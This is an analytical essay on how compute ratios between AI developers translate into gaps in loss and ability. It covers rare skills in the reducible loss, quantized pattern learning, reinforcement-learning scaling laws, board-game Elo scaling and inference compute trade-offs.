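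## Rare skills and the last part of the reducible loss

Loss is an average over tokens, so a skill that few tokens depend on has little effect on it. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on following a difficult legal argument. A model that can follow it gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent, and a model that can't gives it 1 per cent. Their losses on that token differ by ln 90, or about 4.5 nats, but this changes the average loss by only 0.000045 nats per token.

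On Epoch's fit, a developer with 10²⁸ FLOP reaches a loss 0.014 nats lower than one with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is enough to account for about 300 skills of this kind. But slightly better predictions of common words could also account for the whole gap. Anyone who expects a compute lead to keep its value while the loss gap shrinks is assuming that much of the gap consists of rare skills.

### Image classifiers that kept improving

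The most often cited evidence for this view comes from images. Henighan and colleagues took transformers they had trained to generate 32×32-pixel images and turned them into classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which they shrank to the same size. They removed the layer that predicts the next token, averaged the network's activations over each image, and fed the average to a new single-layer classifier. Then they trained the entire network on the labels. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes on the labels from scratch.

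The generative loss of these models followed 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13) nats per token, where N is the number of parameters. Above about ten million parameters, the curve visibly bent towards its floor of 2.20. But the classification loss and error rate kept falling as pure power laws in model size. Small models gained almost nothing from pre-training, while large ones learned the labels faster and much better than networks trained from scratch, which overfitted. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the "last few bits" near the irreducible loss contain a great deal of important information about the content of images.

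ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so knowing an image's class can lower the loss on that image by at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. On the fit, a model with ten million parameters has a total loss of about 7,400 nats over an image's 3,072 tokens. Knowing the class would therefore lower the generative loss by less than 0.1 per cent.

But these models still had substantial reducible loss left. At ten million parameters, the fit gives a reducible loss of 0.21 nats per token, or about 650 nats per image, and a tenfold increase in size removes only 26 per cent of it. The total loss had flattened while the reducible loss was still falling along its power law. If both the reducible loss and the classification error are power laws in model size, then the error is a power of the reducible loss. For two developers with a fixed compute ratio, the ratio of their error rates would then stay constant, while the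 difference would shrink as both scaled up.

Henighan and colleagues also offer another interpretation, that pre-training works as a regulariser. If so, the experiment provides less evidence about what the last part of the loss contains.

They also measured the loss of every model on 1,000 randomly chosen test images to look for irregular behaviour hidden by the average. In essentially all cases, the loss on a single image followed its own smooth power law plus a constant. A quick check on text sequences gave the same pattern. However, the loss on an image or a passage is still an average over many tokens, so these checks could miss a sudden improvement on a few of them.

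### The last sliver of loss

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist (nost) examined the argument that scaling up language models leads to human-level AI. According to this argument, more compute lowers the loss, and a model that predicted text perfectly would need most human abilities, including the ability to write an advanced mathematics textbook. nost accepted both points but objected that they leave open how much compute human-level AI would take. Most of the abilities people care about might depend on a tiny final reduction in loss toward the entropy of text, too small to distinguish from sampling noise without vastly larger test sets.

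On Epoch's fit, a reducible loss of 0.001 nats requires about 10³⁶ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, getting there from 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 16 years. Until then, neither of two developers with a fixed compute ratio would have the abilities in question, so the ratio would make no difference to who has them.

A few hundred passages that require the legal skill would be enough to detect it. Detecting it with ordinary text, through an average gap of 0.000045 nats, would take about 470 million tokens, assuming that the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

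nost also gave a reason to doubt that abilities stay hidden until the end. Surprise rises steeply as the probability of the right token falls, so raising that probability from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the loss by as much as raising it from 50 to 100 per cent. Training should therefore improve a model's worst abilities first, and a larger model should be a little better at everything. In this view a rare skill appears early, in a weak and unreliable form, and improves gradually.

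A disagreement about how well small models know the American presidents illustrates the difference. The OpenAI paper with the image experiment had reported that small models could not distinguish questions about the first and second presidents and answered "George Washington" to both, while models with about 3 billion parameters got both right. nost gave smaller models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at the probabilities they assigned to the next name. The right name was often among a model's top ten guesses without being its first.

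This argument has a gap, because training weights each token equally. If only one token in 100,000 requires a skill, a steep loss on that token does little to help the model learn it. Later, nost added that in preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large set of varied tasks, performance on two tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, and no longer fully endorsed everything in the post.

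The post's unfinished last part concerns an idea that Sharma and Kaplan published in 2020. The patterns in text might form a shape like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others, and only very large models could resolve the thin ones. nost added that the thin directions might contain many of the high-level abilities. In this picture, once a model has mastered the wide directions, its loss falls more slowly. The lower compute exponent would narrow the multiplicative gap between two developers just as the important abilities began to appear.

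### Skills in order of frequency

A more precise account of the last part of the loss starts from the idea that knowledge comes in discrete pieces. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the pieces quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns them in order of how often text uses them. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, call them patterns and write the reducible loss as

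R ∝ Σ p_k·q_k

where p_k is the frequency of the k-th most common pattern and q_k is the share of it that the model has yet to learn, from 1 (nothing learned) to 0 (mastered). If the model learns frequent patterns first and the boundary between learned and unlearned is sharp, then q_k is close to 0 up to some rank n and close to 1 beyond it. The reducible loss is then the total frequency of the patterns after the n-th.

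Both models assume that the frequencies follow a power law, p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)). Adding up the tail gives approximately

Σ p_k over k > n ∝ ∫ from n to ∞ of x^(−(1+a)) dx = n^(−a)/a

so the reducible loss falls as n^(−a). Since compute-optimal training also gives R ∝ C^(−γ), the number of patterns learned must grow as

n ∝ C^(γ/a)

Zou and colleagues work out how each resource limits n. If data is scarce, a model can learn only the patterns that appear in the training text, so n ∝ D^(1/(1+a)) for D tokens and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent is the same if the model must see a pattern several times to learn it. If parameters are scarce, n grows as a power of N no greater than 1. If training steps are scarce, the limit on n depends on how strongly training favours frequent patterns. The tightest of the three limits determines the loss.

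They tested this on an artificial task with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, where they could set the frequencies. The boundary between learned and unlearned patterns was sharp and moved at the predicted rate as the amount of data grew. The test confirms the mathematics, but it can't show whether real text consists of independent patterns with power-law frequencies.

We can estimate a for real text from the data law by setting a/(1+a) equal to Epoch's data exponent of 0.366, which gives a = 0.58. With γ = 0.178, n grows as C^0.31, so with ten times the compute, a developer's model learns about 2.04 times as many patterns.

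### Patterns that only the stronger developer has learned

This ratio of 2.04 is the same at every scale. The table arbitrarily assumes that a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP has learned one million patterns. The rival always has a tenth of the developer's compute.

| Stronger developer's compute (FLOP) | Patterns learned, stronger | Patterns learned, weaker | Learned only by the stronger | Absolute loss gap (nats per token) | Loss gap per such pattern (billionths of a nat) |
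|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1.00 million | 0.49 million | 0.51 million | 0.048 | 94 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.04 million | 1.00 million | 1.04 million | 0.032 | 31 |
| 10²⁷ | 4.15 million | 2.04 million | 2.11 million | 0.021 | 10 |
| 10²⁸ | 8.46 million | 4.15 million | 4.31 million | 0.014 | 3.3 |

From the top row to the bottom, the loss gap falls by 70 per cent, while the number of patterns that only the stronger developer has learned grows more than eightfold. These patterns are much rarer in the bottom row, so each contributes less to the average loss. Each stays exclusive to the stronger developer for only 1.4 years, the usual delay at fivefold growth in compute.

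Whether the stronger developer's lead in ability is growing therefore depends on how much rare patterns are worth. A rare pattern may be the spelling of a village's name or the step that completes a proof. If the value of the k-th pattern falls as k^(−w), the total value of the patterns that only the stronger developer has learned changes with scale as n^(1−w). The next table gives this total relative to the first column.

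| Value of a pattern | 10²⁵ against 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ against 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ against 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ against 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its frequency in text (w = 1.58) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Inversely proportional to its rank (w = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same for every pattern (w = 0) | 1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

In the first row, value means the same thing as loss, so the lead shrinks with the loss gap. In the last row, the lead grows, although the weaker developer always has 49 per cent of what the stronger one has. The middle row is the dividing line between a shrinking lead and a growing one. A pattern that appears in text a tenth as often as another ranks about 4.3 times lower, and at the dividing line it is worth 23 per cent as much. The absolute lead grows if rarer patterns typically keep more of their value than that, and shrinks if they keep less. With the original Chinchilla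 fit, the threshold is 19 per cent, so the choice of fit matters little.

Nobody has measured the value of patterns in this way, and how often a pattern appears in text is a poor measure of its value. For example, cookie notices are far more common on web pages than explanations of how to design a chip. This example favours the last row of the table over the first, but most of the rarest patterns may be trivia.

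The calculation also assumes a supply of fresh text. Xu and colleagues use the same theory to explain why model size and unique data limit each other, and assume that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. Under that assumption, two developers with the same fixed stock of text would face the same limit on n, and the number of patterns learned only by the stronger developer's model would eventually fall towards zero.

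### Whether models learn this way

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on toy datasets and then on language models, where they grouped tokens by their gradients (the changes each token would make to the model's parameters). They tentatively found that the frequencies of the resulting skills follow a power law that matches the scaling exponent.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence for stepwise learning. Wang tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and runs of up to 300 billion tokens. Most of the improvement on a token happened in a short interval, and Wang described this improvement with an S-curve. The spread of these learning times was enough to reconstruct how the total loss changed with training steps, data and model size.

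If the same holds at the frontier, the remaining reducible loss consists largely of tokens that the model hasn't yet learned to predict, which supports discrete patterns more than nost's gradual levelling. But Wang's runs used at most about 10²² FLOP, and a sudden improvement on a token doesn't show that the token required a valuable skill, or that models learn the most frequent skills first.

The order of learning is the weakest part of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes alternatives, including a "domino" model in which learning one skill speeds up the next. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which broad training provides the prerequisites for a narrower skill and language models learn component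 tasks before the tasks that combine them. A skill would then become learnable once the model had learned its parts, however common the skill was. The ratio of 2.04 would no longer hold, because it assumes that skills are learned in order of frequency, but the delay of 1.4 years would still hold if the order were the same for both developers.

### Evidence that typical tokens matter more

In two experiments, *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean loss per token with the median, which describes a typical token, and with the 95th percentile, which describes the hardest tokens. The 95th percentile was not the best predictor of scores on practical tasks, which suggests that those scores don't depend mainly on the hardest tokens.

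In the first experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, 120 invented facts in 20 phrasings each, and tested it on 10 other phrasings of each fact. Between the fifth and the twelfth pass over the training examples, the mean loss rose by 60 per cent and the 95th percentile by 47 per cent, while the median stayed close to zero. The share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 per cent. Over all 12 passes, the correlation between the share of wrong answers and the median loss was 0.84, compared with 0.27 for the mean loss.

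In the second, they trained models of 34 million parameters to write children's stories. One model served as the teacher, and students of the same size learned to imitate its predictions. They trained some students on only the teacher's five most probable tokens at each step, which gave those students no information about less likely tokens.

| | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Story quality (1 to 5) |
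|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all of the teacher's probabilities | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 5 only | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

Each quality score is an average over 200 stories, judged by another language model. The student with the worst mean loss and the worst tail got the highest score, but only 0.05 points above the teacher's. Across the 15 saved copies of the teacher and its students, quality had a correlation of −0.94 with the median loss and −0.22 with the mean.

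This shows that a model can be worse on hard tokens and no worse at a task. A third comparison is more relevant to two developers who differ mainly in compute. Guo and colleagues also trained models of different sizes in the ordinary way, with different learning rates. For these models, mean loss predicted quality as well as median loss did, with a correlation of −0.98, and all parts of the loss improved together. The tasks were also unlikely to reward rare skills, since recalling a fact and telling a simple story depend on getting typical tokens right.

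Making models larger also seems to have helped mainly on common words, at least in older open models. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) measured the loss of the Pythia models on the 2,500 most frequent words of a large web collection. The loss fell from 4.48 nats per word at 160 million parameters to 3.76 at 1 billion and 3.38 at 6.9 billion. The study concludes that larger models improve on frequent words and effectively ignore rare ones. But predicting a frequent word can require a rare skill. For example, "not" is a common word, but predicting it in a court's decision may require understanding the case.

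### Weighting tokens by their relevance

The average treats every token as equally important, and a different weighting might make loss track ability more closely. For *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) first trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on a set of reasoning tasks. They then gave each token in a set of test texts its own weight and used the weighted average loss to measure one ability. They converted this loss into a benchmark score with an S-curve, as Meta did for Llama 3. A small layer added to a frozen language model produces the weights. Ge and colleagues alternated between fitting the curve to known benchmark scores and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. From a set of more than 50 open models, they used the smaller ones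 for the fit and predicted the scores of larger ones from the same families. On six benchmarks, the squared error of the predictions was around 0.001, so they were typically off by about 3 percentage points.

The method succeeds partly because most of the 550 texts came from the benchmarks and it chooses weights that predict scores on them. Still, the result shows that a fairly small part of the loss can contain most of the information about a particular ability.

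Weighting tokens by importance can enlarge the gap between two developers' losses without changing its trend. If the important tokens are 1 per cent of the text, the losses may differ several times more on those tokens than on average. But if the loss on this fixed set of tokens also follows a power law towards a floor, the gap still shrinks as both developers scale up at a constant compute ratio. The lead lasts only if new, rarer tokens keep becoming important as models improve, as in the frequency-ordered model.

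### Ranks instead of probabilities

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss in a different way. For every token, they counted how many other tokens the model rated as more probable than the right one. The count is 0 if the right token came first and 4 if it came fifth. They then separated the loss into three parts:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

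Error-entropy is the entropy of the distribution of these counts, so it depends only on how the model ranks tokens. Self-alignment is a KL divergence that measures how far the model's probabilities are from its own error rates at each rank. Confidence is the logarithm of a sum over all ranks, where each term is the average probability the model gives the right token when it has that rank.

Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, error-entropy fitted a power law in model size better than the total loss did in most cases, and the other two terms showed no consistent trend. The improvement is modest. With all the models combined, R² on Wikipedia text is 0.863 for error-entropy and 0.842 for the total loss. Error-entropy makes up a smaller share of the loss as models grow, and Yan and colleagues argue that this is why the loss falls more slowly than a power law in very large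 models. An irreducible loss would also produce this slowdown.

If they are right, two large models with nearly equal losses could differ in ways the loss doesn't show, because the irregular terms may be larger than the gap between the two losses. A developer can also change its model's loss by making all its probabilities more or less extreme, which leaves the ranking of possible next tokens unchanged.

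But models can also differ in ways that their rankings don't show. For the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the stronger and the weaker model both rank heads first, so both have the same error-entropy, which equals the entropy of the coin. Their whole reducible loss, which is almost four times as large for the weaker model, is in the self-alignment term. The stronger model would be more useful for betting on the coin, but error-entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

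## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on inference

The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas describe only pre-training, but developers also spend compute on two later stages, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding exercises, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model. A developer can spend more compute on each answer by letting the model reason longer or try several times.

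For both reinforcement learning and inference, the limit is a 100 per cent success rate or, in a board game, perfect play, rather than the entropy of text. Researchers do not have to estimate these limits from a slight bend in a curve, as they do with the irreducible loss E, although a particular model may level off well short of them.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of the compute it had spent on pre-training. The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. If o1's ratio of RL to pre-training compute was close to R1-Zero's, which is a guess, a tenfold increase in RL with pre-training unchanged would take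 RL to about 27 per cent of all training compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) measures RL compute in training steps and does not give its share of the total.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, estimated the best share of compute to spend on RL, on a small scale. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles, with 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. In their fitted law, this share rises with the compute budget, from about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one of 680 million.

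The share of training compute spent on RL affects how much a compute ratio matters. If the stronger developer spends 3.6 per cent of its training compute on RL, a rival with a tenth of the total can match that RL run by spending 36 per cent of its own. This may partly explain why Chinese developers produced reasoning models so soon after OpenAI. If the stronger developer spends 27 per cent, the rival can't match the run even with its whole budget.

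### A success rate with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, rises with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 attempts each, and fitted

P = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

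where C is the RL compute, P₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B determines how steep the curve is. In their longest run, the curve they had fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000.

Rearranging the formula shows what a constant compute ratio does:

(P − P₀) / (A − P) = (C/C_mid)^B

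The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. If two developers' RL compute stays in the ratio r and they share the same curve, this quantity stays r^B times larger for the stronger one, but the gap in their pass rates still closes as both approach the ceiling. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent, and B is 2, close to the 2.01 that Khatri and colleagues found for their recommended recipe. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the stronger developer leads by 0.4 percentage points when its compute is a tenth of C_mid. The lead is 19.6 points at both C_mid and ten times C_mid, then falls back to 0.4 points at a hundred times C_mid.

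However, the ceiling depends on the training recipe and the pre-trained model. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02. Two developers who differed only in this detail would stay nine points apart even with unlimited RL compute. (The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other preferred choices.) A much larger model from Meta overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute, so a developer that leads in pre-training starts RL on a higher curve.

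The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that it is mainly useful for predicting the end of a run from its beginning, and so for comparing recipes on the same starting model, which is a much narrower use than the pre-training laws have.

### Gains proportional to the logarithm of compute

In the middle of such an S-curve, the pass rate rises by about the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. Two developers whose compute stays in a fixed ratio therefore stay about the same number of points apart. Meta reports this kind of growth for Muse Spark, both in the share of training problems solved on the first attempt and in the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

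The middle of the curve doesn't last, and it is hard to predict where it will end. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line in log compute and the curve with a ceiling to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99. They then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, but the run on mathematics and coding problems levelled off, so the straight line overpredicted its scores. A constant lead measured over a doubling of compute is therefore weak evidence that the lead will last.

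Shen and colleagues connect the straight-line stage to pre-training loss. Their law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt is

S = f(L) + g·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pre-training loss, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference level. At high RL compute, pre-training loss ranked the models' puzzle scores almost perfectly (a rank correlation of −0.99). The slope g was larger for models that had trained on more text. The same pattern appeared in a test on mathematics, with 14 saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model that had trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

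If both developers have the same slope, the RL term adds g·log₁₀ r to the stronger one's lead at every scale. A pre-training lead would add to this by making the stronger developer's slope steeper. But f is not a straight line, so the law doesn't determine what happens to the part of the lead that comes from a shrinking loss gap. Shen and colleagues limit the law to puzzles their models were not yet close to mastering.

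### Failure rates that fall as a power of compute

The failure rate is 1 minus the pass rate. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on over 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Their Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the failure rate F fell as a power of RL compute, F ∝ C^(−k), with an exponent that grows with the number of parameters N:

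k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

For the Qwen2.5 base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. The exponent is therefore 0.047 at 7 billion parameters and 0.114 at 72 billion.

This law has the same form as the one for reducible loss, with the failure rate in place of the loss in nats. If two developers scale up at a fixed compute ratio, the ratio of their models' failure rates stays constant, while the difference in success rates shrinks. For example, if the weaker developer's model fails on 20 per cent of tasks and the stronger developer's on 10 per cent, the rates will be 2 and 1 per cent after both scale up far enough.

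| Failure rates, weaker and stronger | Ratio of failure rates | Lead in success rate | Tasks in a row at even odds, weaker | Tasks in a row at even odds, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 2 | 10 points | 3 | 7 |
| 10% and 5% | 2 | 5 points | 7 | 14 |
| 2% and 1% | 2 | 1 point | 34 | 69 |

The last two columns use Sinha and colleagues' formula for how many steps a model can complete in a row with a 50% chance of success. By the bottom row, the stronger model's lead on a single task has almost disappeared. On work that consists of many such tasks, with no chance to correct a mistake, the stronger model still completes twice as many in a row, and the difference has grown from 4 tasks to 35.

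A compute ratio of 10 to 1 produces twice the failures only if k is 0.30. Moving from the top row to the bottom then takes about 2,100 times more compute, or almost five years at fivefold annual growth. Tan and colleagues measured much lower exponents. At 72 billion parameters, a 10 to 1 ratio gives 1.3 times the failures, and moving from the top row to the bottom would take 570 million times more compute. A model with a tenth of the RL compute of the one that failed on 44 per cent of problems would fail on 57 per cent. This gap of 13 points would shrink to 10 if both models' RL compute increased tenfold, and to 8 after another tenfold increase.

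The measured failure rates run only from about 94 to 43 per cent, a narrow range for distinguishing a power law from a curve with a floor. Tan and colleagues give an alternative formula that also fits their data well and adds an irreducible failure rate and a term that depends on model size. Under that formula, two developers with models of the same size would approach the same failure rate, so the ratio between their failure rates would fall towards 1.

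The shortage of text that limits pre-training may matter less for reinforcement learning. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed but reused a smaller set of problems up to 25 times, the results hardly changed. Signs of overfitting appeared at 100 repetitions.

### How much a success or failure can teach

RL may be an inefficient way to learn, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During most of pre-training, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information. In RL on a task that either succeeds or fails, the model writes a chain of reasoning and then receives at most one bit. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that tasks that take a person more than an hour require about a million tokens, which makes the information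 per unit of compute roughly a million times smaller than in pre-training.

An outcome gives a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If a model fails with probability F, the expected information is

−F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂ (1 − F)

which is 0.72 bits at a failure rate of 20 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent and 0.08 at 1 per cent. Each attempt therefore teaches less as a model becomes more reliable, which is a reason to doubt that failure rates will keep falling at a constant exponent.

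Ord lists several objections to his own argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may not reach them in either kind of training. Graded rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit. Much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worthless, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

The 3 bits per token also include the entropy of the text, from which an ideal learner learns nothing new about how to predict it. It learns only from the reducible part, which on Epoch's fit is 0.095 nats, or 0.14 bits, per token at 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only this part cuts pre-training's advantage over 10,000-token chains from about 30,000-fold to about 1,400-fold. The advantage could be larger, because success in RL is partly luck and a single outcome may carry much less than one bit of information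 about how to improve.

A few bits may also have a large effect if RL mostly selects among methods that a model already has, since picking one of a thousand known strategies takes only about ten bits. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24, and only 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it reinforced wrong moves but also made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely.

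Ord argues that RL succeeds because it produces depth in the areas developers train on, without the breadth that came with pre-training. Experiments partly support this. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved other mathematics tests but barely changed results in coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen and a Gemma model the same RL training on mathematics, and many scores in other subjects rose for one model and fell for the other.

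Low efficiency doesn't by itself change the effect of a compute ratio, because both developers need the same amount of compute per bit. Poor transfer between subjects might change it. If every subject needed its own RL run of a given size, a developer with ten times the RL compute could cover ten times as many subjects. That tenfold difference is much larger than the 1.51-fold difference in reducible loss, though the later subjects would probably be worth less than the first.

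### Playing strength in board games

Board games show what happens when two developers' systems compete directly. A system's strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and a system rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

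On every board, the best rating for a given training compute first stayed flat, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and then levelled off at perfect play. Because the rating on the rising part is linear in the logarithm of compute, a player trained with ten times its opponent's compute would score about 95 per cent, whether the two had trained on 10¹² and 10¹³ operations or on 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

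Neumann and Gros restated this as a power law. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players for Connect Four and Pentago, with six repetitions of each configuration. The expected score of player i against player j was

1 / (1 + (C_j/C_i)^α)

which contains the two players' compute only as a ratio. The exponent α was 0.55 in both games, and Neumann and Gros calculate about 1.3 from Jones's data. They don't know why Hex differs, though Jones's networks grew in depth as well as width. With α at 0.55, a tenfold compute advantage gives an expected score of 78 per cent.

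Jones described a simple game that behaves in the same way, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with r times as many draws as its opponent wins with probability r/(r + 1), so a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, close to the result in Hex. Training might then amount to collecting strategies, with the better strategy winning, but Jones said the resemblance might be a coincidence.

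On a given board, the stronger player reaches perfect play first, and the weaker one catches up once its own compute has grown tenfold. But each additional row and column raises the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. With compute growing fivefold a year, adding a row and column every 1.2 years would keep both players on the rising part of the curve, and the stronger one's lead would stay at 500 points indefinitely.

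Neumann and Gros also measured the networks' loss on positions whose correct evaluation came from a program that solves the game. This loss predicted playing strength poorly, so the gap in loss can shrink without the gap in strength shrinking. The games were small and had complete information, but the outcome also depends on relative strength when AI systems act against each other, as in trading or attacking and defending computer networks.

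### Compute spent on each answer

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to try repeatedly. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Cheng and colleagues average 1 − (1 − p)^N over the tasks in a benchmark and call the result Pass@N. Pass@N counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, so it describes useful ability only where someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running a program's tests.

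For a single task, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. Across many tasks it falls far more slowly, because the remaining failures are increasingly on tasks with a tiny chance of success per attempt, p. After RL on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' model solved 9.9 per cent of problems in BoxNet, a planning task, with one attempt and 51.0 per cent with 1,024. If every problem had had a 9.9 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead, each tenfold increase in attempts divided the failure rate by only about 1.2 on average.

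A power law can arise if the values of p are spread between 0 and 1 with density 0.3·p^(−0.7), so that many tasks have a very small chance of success. The average failure rate is then about 0.9·N^(−0.3). A developer who makes 150 attempts per task fails on 20 per cent of tasks, and one who makes 1,500 fails on 10 per cent. If each makes about 2,150 times more attempts, their failure rates fall to 2 and 1 per cent, as in the table of failure rates.

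The gains from RL and from repeated attempts overlap. Cheng and colleagues most often found that RL raised the success rate at the first attempt but lowered it over 1,024 attempts, so part of the gain from RL would disappear for a developer who could make that many attempts. On BoxNet, however, RL also raised the success rate over 1,024 attempts, from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, spending compute on more pre-training often raised the success rate over 16 attempts further than spending the same compute on RL.

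A model can also use more compute per answer by reasoning longer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the error rate on a mathematics competition against the number of reasoning tokens and reports that the fit extrapolates accurately. Khatri and colleagues found that a model allowed to write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt during RL, instead of 14,000, improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling.

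Jones measured how training compute and inference compute substitute for each other by varying the number of positions that each player searched before a move on the 9×9 board. Ten times the training compute cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the player hardly searched at all. Each trained network's strength levelled off as its search grew, so more search couldn't make up for every deficit in training.

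A country with a tenth of its rival's compute can therefore still produce some equally good answers by using more compute on each. If Jones's trade-off between training and inference compute held for language models, which is a large assumption, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need 15 times the inference compute per answer. With a tenth of the chips to run it on, the country could produce about one equally good answer for every 150 from its rival. The disadvantage is only tenfold in RAND's count of virtual employees, which assumes that both countries' models are equally good.
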